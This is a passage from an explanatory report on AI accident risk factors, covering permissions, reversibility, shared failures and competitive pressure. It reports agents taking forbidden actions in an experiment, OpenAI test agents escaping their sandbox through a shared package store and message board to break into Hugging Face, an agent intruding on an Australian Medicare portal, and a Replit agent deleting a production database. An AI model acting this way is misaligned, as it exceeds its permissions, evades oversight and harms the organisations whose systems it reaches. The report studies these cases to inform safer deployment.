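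Unfamiliar conditions weaken the fallback as well as the model, because both were tested in familiar ones. For example, the hospital might have tested the model on adults and then opened a children's ward. It could keep the model out of that ward until the model has passed enough tests there, just as a driverless fleet could stay out of fog. This is simple when a patient's age or the weather identifies the new conditions, but much harder when the change is one nobody thought to record, such as a new scanner that produces slightly different images.

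The risk from a learned component depends on what happens after it gives a wrong answer. One hospital might use its tumour model to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, so an error delays a diagnosis by a few hours. Another might send patients home without a radiologist reading their scans if the model finds nothing, so the same error can leave a cancer untreated for years. The first hospital can reasonably start with a few thousand tests and learn from its mistakes. The second needs far stronger evidence about the same model, and without it, needs a radiologist to read the scans.

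## Permissions and irreversible actions

A system's permissions are the data, tools and actions that its operator has given it access to. They limit the harm a wrong answer can do, whatever caused the error. A hospital that lets its tumour model send patients home has given it broader permissions than a hospital that only uses the model to order a queue. Arnold and Toner's 2021 list of risk factors leaves out permissions, which matter more now that companies connect AI agents to email accounts, databases and payment systems.

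Permissions differ from capability, which is how much a system can do, and from autonomy, which is how much it does without a person's approval. Suppose a company tests two agents for managing its mailbox. One is a highly capable model that works unsupervised but can only read messages. The other is a much weaker model that asks before most actions but can delete messages permanently. The second agent is less capable and less autonomous, but only it can destroy the company's correspondence.

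*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It describes an agent's authority by the tools it can use to read information, the tools it can use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass. It also separates permission to propose a change from permission to make it. The evidence it found is fairly strong for agents that retrieve information or diagnose faults, but much thinner for agents that can do the most damage, those that change live systems.

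### Reversibility

An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects easily and before they do much harm. Reversibility is a matter of degree, measured by the time, effort and money needed to undo the action, and it depends on the surrounding system as well as on the action.

Suppose a company's AI agent pays $50,000 to the wrong supplier. While the bank is still holding the payment, the company can cancel it with a phone call. Once the money arrives, the company has to ask for it back. An honest supplier might return it within a week, but if the supplier has gone bankrupt, the company may lose nearly all of it.

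Suppose an agent deletes the company's order database at 6 p.m., and the last backup ran at midnight. Staff restore the backup in four hours, but 18 hours of orders are missing and someone has to reconstruct them from emails and receipts. If the same password opens both the database and the backups, one mistake can destroy both and make the deletion irreversible. A deletion can also become irreversible if nobody notices it in time. If the agent deletes only the records of a few dormant customers, and the company keeps each backup for 30 days, staff who notice on day 31 have no backup that still contains those records.

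An action can be easy to undo and still have irreversible effects. Closing a valve takes seconds and costs nothing, but if the open valve released chlorine, closing it does not bring back the gas or heal anyone who breathed it. Similarly, an agent with read-only access to patients' records cannot delete them, but if it repeats them in a public report, withdrawing the report does not make readers forget what they saw.

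An operator can let an agent take reversible actions and check a sample of its work afterward. Later checks can't undo an irreversible action, so the operator needs to require approval beforehand or withhold the permission.

### The Missing Boundary experiment

An operator can tell an agent not to take a dangerous action, or can make the action impossible. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested how much each of these matters. They gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated workplace, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release, and varied three factors:

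- **Goal pressure.** The instructions either did or did not add urgency, such as an imminent release deadline.
- **Constraint degradation.** Partway through the task, the agent either kept its full instructions or received a summary that left out the prohibitions. Software for agents often summarises earlier steps, because a long task can outgrow the amount of text a model can take in.
- **Unsafe opportunity.** The agent either did or did not gain access to a tool that could carry out a forbidden action, such as deleting messages. It always had a permitted way to proceed without that tool.

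Each factor had two settings, giving eight conditions. Five models each attempted six tasks five times per condition, for 1,200 runs in all. Ying and colleagues counted a violation only if an unauthorised action took effect in the simulation, not if an agent considered the action or tried it and failed.

| Share of runs with a violation | Low pressure | High pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibitions kept, no forbidden action possible | 0% | 0% |
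| Prohibitions kept, forbidden action possible | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Prohibitions omitted, no forbidden action possible | 0% | 0% |
| Prohibitions omitted, forbidden action possible | 49.3% | 60.7% |

Each rate covers 150 runs. (The paper combines the 8.7% and 10.0% into a single rate of 9.33%, but its other totals imply the split.)

No violations occurred in the 600 runs in which the agent had no tool that could carry out a forbidden action. The study counts only unauthorised effects, so its design guaranteed this result, and the result is not evidence about how the models behave. But it illustrates the advantage of withholding a permission, which prevents the action however the model behaves, as long as the agent has no other route to it.

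In tasks where a forbidden action was possible, keeping the instructions that prohibited it in view cut the violation rate from 55% to 9.33%. Even at the lower rate, an agent would still be unfit for most live systems.

Ying and colleagues then ran ten new tasks under high pressure, with a forbidden action available. Without the prohibitions, 62% of 250 runs ended in a violation, ranging from 30% to 92% depending on the model. With the prohibitions restored, none of 250 runs did. How well instructions work therefore seems to depend on the task, and even zero violations in 250 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%.

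In one of these tasks, the operator told the agent to prepare a plan for returning a failed product to an earlier version and prohibited it from carrying out the plan. If a preliminary check failed, the agent had to wait for the person in charge of the release. The summary included the failed check and an available earlier version but left out the prohibition, and the agent changed the live product. When the summary included the prohibition, the same model asked for permission. Across four tasks, there were no violations in 100 runs with summaries that kept the prohibitions, so summarising alone did not cause the violations.

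The experiment shows what happens when a summary omits the rules and a forbidden tool is available, but not how often the two occur together in real deployments. Ying and colleagues created both conditions deliberately, and they warn that their pooled rates are not deployment rates. The models may also behave differently when real money or records are at stake, and a real system can offer forbidden actions that nobody has thought of.

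In at least one real case, an agent broke a rule that its permissions did not enforce. Ying and colleagues cite a July 2025 report in Tom's Hardware that an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is allowed to change the live software. Replit's chief executive apologised. The agent could delete the database whatever its instructions were, so a company that wants to enforce a freeze on an agent can withdraw the agent's permission to change live data until the freeze ends.

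### Hugging Face, July 2026

In the simulation, the researchers decided which actions were possible. OpenAI thought it had set similar limits in July 2026, when it tested how well its models could attack software. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that, for the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure the models' full abilities.

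Each agent worked on its own virtual computer. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal store of software packages, which could reach the internet. Until early July, many agents also used the same login for the store. Agents got around both barriers by leaving messages for one another in the store and exploiting flaws in it to get online.

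*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research (both AI safety organisations), spent six days at OpenAI. Their counts are approximate because they relied heavily on AI tools to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data.

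According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained limited internal data and credentials for production systems. Hugging Face could replace the credentials but could not undo the disclosure of the data.

People at both companies noticed parts of the activity at different times:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
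| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to the message board and the evaluation behind it | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After the package store failed, responders found that someone or something had taken control of it | They took it offline and tightened access, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
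| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and investigating |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion | It told Hugging Face, and made the connection public on 21 July |

The on-call decision of 27 June came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI could have restarted the evaluation with the same weaknesses. But a full investigation could already have examined the message board, the internet access and the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could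 have led to an earlier response.

Keeping the rules in view worked well in the simulation but might not have been enough here. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. But in transcripts published in August, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the intended scope. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined despite recognising this.

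Many of the agents also had tasks that they could not complete legitimately. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In the simulation, agents always had a permitted way to proceed, so the small effect of goal pressure there may not apply to agents with impossible tasks.

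The attack is weak evidence about the AI products customers use. In a later test, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. This is the company's own result, but it is consistent with the wider point that an agent's environment affects how it behaves as well as what it can access.

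### The Medicare statistics portal, June 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had started on a hacking test, but three weeks earlier, another internal OpenAI agent broke into a government website in Australia during a routine research task. It was looking for public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*.

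The agent could reach public websites but had no account on the portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Only the portal's own security separated the published figures from its internal files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get unpublished data from another agency and turned to the portal. It found a way to run its own instructions on the server, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. Like the Hugging Face agents, it lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models.

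OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the event. Agency staff found the email the next afternoon in an inbox for public tip-offs and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI could choose whether to report the breach, as it and Anthropic later acknowledged to parliament, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

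OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, so this appears to have been a near miss rather than an accident. The delay would have mattered far more if the agent had copied medical records to a public place, because for almost three months nobody would have been trying to limit their spread.

TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents also found an exposed access key linked to another Australian service, a health reporting system in Victoria, and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. The key gave the agents access that nobody had meant to grant them. An operator's list of permissions can therefore understate what an agent can reach, particularly if the agent has open internet access.

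Operators can also grant access by mistake. Anthropic misconfigured some of its evaluations in 2026, and an agent in a misconfigured test may be able to reach real systems without breaking out first.

### What narrow permissions cost

An agent needs permissions to do its work, and those permissions can also let it do harm. OpenAI gave its agents access to the package store because some tasks required them to install software. After the attack, OpenAI blocked outside network access for the research environment, removed the package store, and began allowing models back one workload at a time, with restrictions.

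Permissions that are too narrow for a task can also create risk. On 8 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to get online through the package store and failed. Operators can reduce this risk by checking that the permissions are sufficient for the task, giving the agent a way to report that it cannot finish, and not treating such a report as a failure.

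Another option is to grant wide permissions but require approval for each action. This slows the work, and people who answer constant requests tend to stop reading them carefully. A rough calculation shows which actions are worth a request. Approval pays for itself if

**cost of a wrong action > cost of one review ÷ (share of actions that are wrong × share of wrong actions the reviewer stops)**

Suppose reviewing an AI agent's action costs $2 of someone's time, the agent gets one action in 100 wrong, and the reviewer stops half of the wrong ones. Approval is then worthwhile for actions that would cost more than $400 to put right if they were wrong. The company should require it before the agent changes live customer records, but not before it edits a test copy that staff can replace in a minute. Requiring approval for everything, including harmless actions, tires reviewers and makes them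 less likely to stop harmful ones. If they stop only 5% of wrong actions, the threshold rises to $4,000.

Human approval is also too weak a safeguard when mistakes are very costly. If 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, each wrong action costs $10 million, and a reviewer stops half of the wrong ones, the expected loss is still $50,000 each time the agent acts. The operator would do better to withhold the permission unless the action is worth more than that, or to make its effects easier to undo.

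A company can make many actions reversible without requiring anyone to approve them. It can move deleted records to a holding area for 30 days, keep its backups behind a login the agent does not have, and delay large payments by a day. Bilal and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for an agent that deals with a slow online service. The agent searches the logs for a cause and proposes a fix, which must pass automatic checks. The fix then goes to a small part of the system first, and the software reverses it if problems appear.

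These measures also have drawbacks. A supplier may object to waiting another day for its money, and a holding area is no use if the law requires immediate deletion. Bilal and colleagues caution that a check that works in conventional network software does not necessarily work with an AI agent.

Once chlorine is in the air, no holding area or backup can recover it. But opening the chemical plant's vents and closing them carry different risks, so if closing them is always safe, the plant can let its model close them at any time and require a person to open them.

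## Many copies, shared suppliers and interacting agents

Narrow permissions limit the harm one copy of an AI system can do, but thousands of copies may make the same mistake on the same day. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts or copies fail together because they share a flaw, an input or a supplier. AI agents can also do harm together without sharing a flaw, because each reacts to what the others do.

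### A thousand vehicles

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless vehicles, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any day. The average is one breakdown a day, whether the vehicles fail independently or all at once:

| | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average breakdowns per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a breakdown | 37% | 99.9% |
| Ten or more vehicles fail on one day | About once in 25,000 years | About once in 1,000 days |
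| All 1,000 fail on one day | Practically never | About once in 1,000 days |

If the operator's tow trucks can clear 20 vehicles a day, they will almost always clear independent breakdowns the same day. Clearing the vehicles stopped by a shared failure would take them 50 days.

Real failures are often only partly shared. Reliability engineers describe this with a beta factor, the fraction of each copy's failures that hit every copy at once. With a beta factor of 5%, the whole fleet fails on one day in 20,000, or about once in 55 years. There is a 91% chance that this doesn't happen in the first five years, in which case the operator's records look almost exactly like those of a fleet with independent failures. A regulator therefore has to ask what the vehicles have in common, because it can learn little about that from a good record.

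Even a small beta factor makes backups much less useful. Two independent controllers that each fail on one day in 1,000 will both fail on one day in a million. With a beta factor of 5%, both fail on about one day in 20,000, roughly fifty times as often.

Copies with the same flaw fail together only if something triggers the flaw in all of them at once. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 driverless taxis in June 2026 because its software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars shared the flaw but came across roadworks at different times, so they did not all fail together. A fix can also reach every car, but it may not work. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later barred the cars from freeways because similar incidents had continued after Waymo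 took corrective action.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a US security company, triggered the same flaw in millions of Windows computers within minutes of reaching them. CrowdStrike sells a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Shortly after 4 a.m. UTC, it sent out a new file of detection settings for the program. The file required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing input from memory it wasn't allowed to access, and crashed. Because the program ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

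CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them. Many of the computers crashed each time they restarted, so they could not download the corrected file and staff had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than 2 million hours.

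CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to all its customers at once, and 8.5 million computers crashed. The fault was in conventional code rather than a learned model, but AI companies can release new versions in the same way. CrowdStrike responded by releasing such files in stages. If it had sent this one to 1% of the machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed.

CrowdStrike's customers had each chosen the product separately, but their systems failed at the same time, much as those of AWS's customers did in October 2025. A company may not know which suppliers its suppliers depend on, so some financial regulators map these dependencies.

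### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. The dark lights could trigger requests from many cars at once, and all of those cars relied on the same limited number of agents.

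Waymo (2026) described the evening in answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless passenger services. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and responses slowed, so some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

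A low failure rate per crossing did not prevent serious disruption. At least three cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, in its account of a city hearing in March 2026. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. (The same account mentions more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.)

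In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That can be plenty if cars need help at different times. Suppose 20 agents cover a city and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to answer. The real backlog would grow more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests. An earlier outage that produced only 30 requests a minute would have given little warning of such a backlog. Waymo says that its procedure, which dates from its early deployment, had worked in smaller outages.

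Fortune (2025) reported that Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Mobile networks may also have contributed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that 5G service failed and cut cars off from the company, whereas Waymo cites the surge in requests.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation from staff. This reduces the load on staff, but people check fewer crossings and the cars share another input. If Waymo marked the wrong area, every car there would act on the same mistake.

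Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would help only if they worked outside the affected area and the cars could still contact them.

The DMV and the Commission both said they were looking into the outage, but the public explanation of its causes still comes largely from Waymo. When the company applied to expand its service, San Diego's transit agency cited the December outage and objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff asked Waymo about its procedures for major disruptions and approved the expansion in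 August. They ruled the transit agency's objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can drive safely. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that by August, Waymo's cars had also contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor had called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

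### How sound agents fail together

Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution that does little harm when one car does it at a dark intersection, but it became dangerous when many cars did it at once. The Australian government report by Reid and colleagues describes a similar problem in AI agents based on language models. Some failures arise only when agents interact, so testing each agent alone cannot reveal them. One agent's error can also grow as others act on it, and spread faster than people can intervene.

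Suppose 20 hospitals use AI agents to buy a medicine from one distributor. Each hospital needs 100 doses a week, and the distributor has 3,000 in stock, enough for a week and a half. The distributor's agent raises the price when a delivery is late. Each hospital's agent orders an extra week's supply when the price rises, in case it rises again. Both rules are sensible and each agent follows its rule perfectly, but one late delivery leads to orders for 4,000 doses. The first 15 hospitals to order get two weeks' supply and the last five get nothing, although there was enough for every patient that week.

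Who can prevent this depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds all the agents involved:

| Tier | Who governs | Where the new risks come from | Who can act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Unexpected joint behaviour and cascading errors | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations follow agreed rules | Conflicting incentives, and other organisations' agents that nobody outside can inspect | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared rules |
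| Open environments | No central authority | Unknown agents that nobody can vouch for, and the collective behaviour of large numbers of agents | Each organisation for its own agents, and groups that agree on common standards and build public infrastructure |

The risks accumulate, so agents in an open environment can also suffer from cascading errors.

If one public health service ran the distributor and all 20 hospitals, it could change the ordering rule. If the hospitals were independent but bought through a shared marketplace, a hospital that stopped hoarding on its own might be left without medicine. The marketplace could solve this by limiting every hospital to its normal order during a shortage. On the open internet, a hospital could keep a reserve or require a person to approve large orders, but it could not stop other buyers from hoarding. Preventing that hoarding would require a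 standard that most buyers adopted or a government rule.

An organisation's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, so it can avoid some risks by keeping them off the open internet. But an organisation that runs every agent may still not know what they are doing. OpenAI had authority over all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it still took weeks to connect the warning signs.

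Reid and colleagues offer a framework for analysing such failures but do not measure how often they happen. They interviewed a selection of companies and found that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across business functions in mid-2026. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time, but coding tools already started extra agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Failures between organisations' agents are therefore mostly a risk that regulators can prepare for before it becomes common.

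### How often different models make the same mistake

Even if hospitals buy their agents from different suppliers, the agents might make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' errors are, using the models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

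| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer in practice | 42% | 60% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for developer and design. Using a different measure, a concurrent study by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the pattern continues, switching suppliers will provide less protection as models improve.

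Random choice is a low standard, however. Exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so two students who had never met would also share more errors than chance predicts. Mistakes in the answer key could inflate the figures too, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as sharing an error. This will happen most often with accurate models. Multiple-choice tests also don't show how often AI agents would take the same harmful action.

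When one model checks another, errors they share can go unnoticed. Suppose a company puts 10,000 four-choice questions to two models, each of which is wrong 10% of the time, and a person reviews only the questions on which they disagree. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on about 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 33, which nobody reviews. If the models give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the rate measured on Helm, the number of unreviewed errors is 60. It rises to 300 if the models also find the same questions hard, so that both are wrong on 500.

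When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake itself, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. A company that replaces human reviewers with a second AI model therefore needs to check some of that model's verdicts against known correct answers.

Kim and colleagues also used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate what happens when many employers use language models to choose whom to interview. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms' choices were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is due to error. But if one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the other firms are less likely to interview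 them than if the firms' choices were unrelated.

### Using different models

Using several models limits how many copies fail at once, but it also gives developers and regulators more systems to check. Suppose the operator of the 1,000 vehicles can either split them between two models or spend the whole testing budget on one. Each of the two models would fail on one day in 1,000, taking all its vehicles with it. Suppose also that twice as much testing halves a model's failure rate:

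| | Two models, 500 vehicles each | One better-tested model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average breakdowns per day | 1 | 0.5 |
| At least 500 vehicles fail on one day | Every 1.4 years | Every 5.5 years |
| All 1,000 fail on one day | Every 2,700 years | Every 5.5 years |

A city should prefer two models if it can cope with 500 stalled vehicles but not 1,000, and the better-tested one if 500 would already block ambulances. San Francisco looks more like the second case, since three badly placed cars were enough to delay emergency crews there.

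The figure of 2,700 years assumes that the two models fail independently. If they share even 10% of their failures, the whole fleet fails about once in 27 years, which is still better than once in 5.5 years. Two models would also have met the same dark traffic lights in San Francisco, so an operator who wants independent failures needs separate inputs as well as separate software.

Another option is to use one model but update a few vehicles at a time. This limits the damage from a fault in a new version, but not from one that every version shares. It also means running different versions side by side, which can be dangerous. Knight Capital's loss, for example, began when one of its eight servers did not receive the new code.

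Diversity is easiest to add when the second system is simple. An operator could program each car to pull over if no remote agent answered within two minutes. This would not require a second driving model, and it would still work if the agents had too many requests or the mobile network failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection. But the car would still need its driving software to find a safe place to stop, so the rule would not help if that software had failed.

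## Competitive pressure

Buying a second model, updating vehicles in stages and paying for spare staff all take time or money, so a firm that fears falling behind a rival has a reason to skip them. Competitive pressure makes accidents more likely by changing the decisions that determine the other risk factors. The firm may test less, release earlier, let an agent act without asking, or give each reviewer more to check, as Uber did when it halved the number of operators in each test car. Competitive pressure fits the definition of a risk factor less neatly than speed or permissions do, because it comes from a firm's situation rather than from the system it runs.

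Several small reductions in safety can combine into a large one. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, with an expected loss of $50,000 a day. One manager shortens testing, and failures rise from 100 a day to 150. Another reduces the number of reviewers, and the share of failures they miss rises from 10% to 15%. A third widens the system's permissions, and the average harm from each missed failure rises from $5,000 to $7,500. Each change alone raises the expected loss by half, which its manager might defend, but together they raise it to about $169,000 a day, more than three times the original figure.

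Deadlines can have the same effect even without a commercial rival. Kroll and colleagues describe "rush cultures", in which teams make up lost time by cutting safety margins. At Chernobyl, operators delayed a safety test until late at night so that the reactor could keep powering factories that had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The late shift did not recognise the danger the delay had created. Kroll and colleagues see parallels in AI companies that reward staff for releases and give safety reviewers no veto, though they do not measure how common these practices are.

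### How practice drifts

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that firms become unsafe by adapting to everyday pressures, and rarely by deciding to. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overwork. Both move the work closer to the point where an accident happens. People can see costs and workloads every day, but they may not find out where that point is until they have passed it.

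The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how this can happen even when people follow procedures. Her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger traced years of decisions about the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to the seals, but the following pattern developed:

1. Hot gas damaged a seal during a flight, and engineers recognised this as a sign of danger.
2. They analysed the damage and concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety.
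3. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.
4. Its safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, so similar damage no longer looked alarming.

Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organization comes to accept repeated departures from its safety standards as normal. In January 1986, engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather. Managers launched anyway, a seal failed, and seven astronauts died. Kroll and colleagues conclude that letting people object is not enough if their objections cannot affect the decision.

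Snook's "practical drift" helps explain why the danger can stay hidden, since each team's shortcuts work well until an emergency forces the teams to rely on one another.

A good safety record can lead firms to gradually relax their safety standards. Suppose a firm cuts its test period from eight weeks to four, and the chance of a serious accident rises from 0.1% to 0.5% per release. The next ten releases still have a 95% chance of passing without a serious accident, and managers may then conclude that the other four weeks were unnecessary. Over 100 releases, however, the chance of at least one serious accident rises from about 10% to 39%.

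Researchers usually find drift by looking back from an accident. They have less reason to study firms that relaxed an overly strict rule without harm, so the cases they collect cannot show how often relaxing a rule is dangerous.

### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an extreme form of competition in which several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

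Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses precautions s, the follower can win only by cutting its own precautions below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to:

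**s ≤ Δ ÷ e**

The leader sets its level of precautions, s, equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ ÷ e), up to a maximum of 1, which represents full precautions. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses s = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40%. If the lead also doubles, the leader takes full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

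The paper's main result is that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, and so can more information about capabilities. The table gives the average chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% |

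When five teams compete, the best two are usually closer together than they would be with fewer teams, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. Information about rivals' progress can also increase the risk, because teams that know they are almost level will cut nearly all their precautions to get ahead.

These results rest on strong assumptions: there is one prize, precautions always slow a team down, and a disaster is equally bad for every team. Teams also know the true risk and choose their precautions only once, with no regulator or customer to influence them. In practice, most AI companies sell products alongside their rivals' and can fix them after release, and a reliable product may sell better. The model explains why a firm might knowingly take a risk it would avoid without rivals, but its percentages are not forecasts.

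### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a well-documented case of competitive pressure affecting safety decisions. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. MCAS used rules written by engineers, not machine learning.

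Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that this competition put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

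Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. Official investigations found problems at several stages:

- **Testing.** In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee criticised Boeing for not telling the regulator. The NTSB (2019) found that Boeing's later tests of pilots' reactions did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off other alarms.
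- **Power.** In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far each time it activated. It still relied on one sensor at a time.
- **Outside review.** A panel of aviation authorities from several countries, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that the documents Boeing gave the US regulator did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function.
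- **Training.** The pilot manuals left MCAS out. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the software.

Boeing also argued that MCAS had already worked well on a military aircraft, according to Kroll and colleagues, but the version on the MAX differed in important ways.

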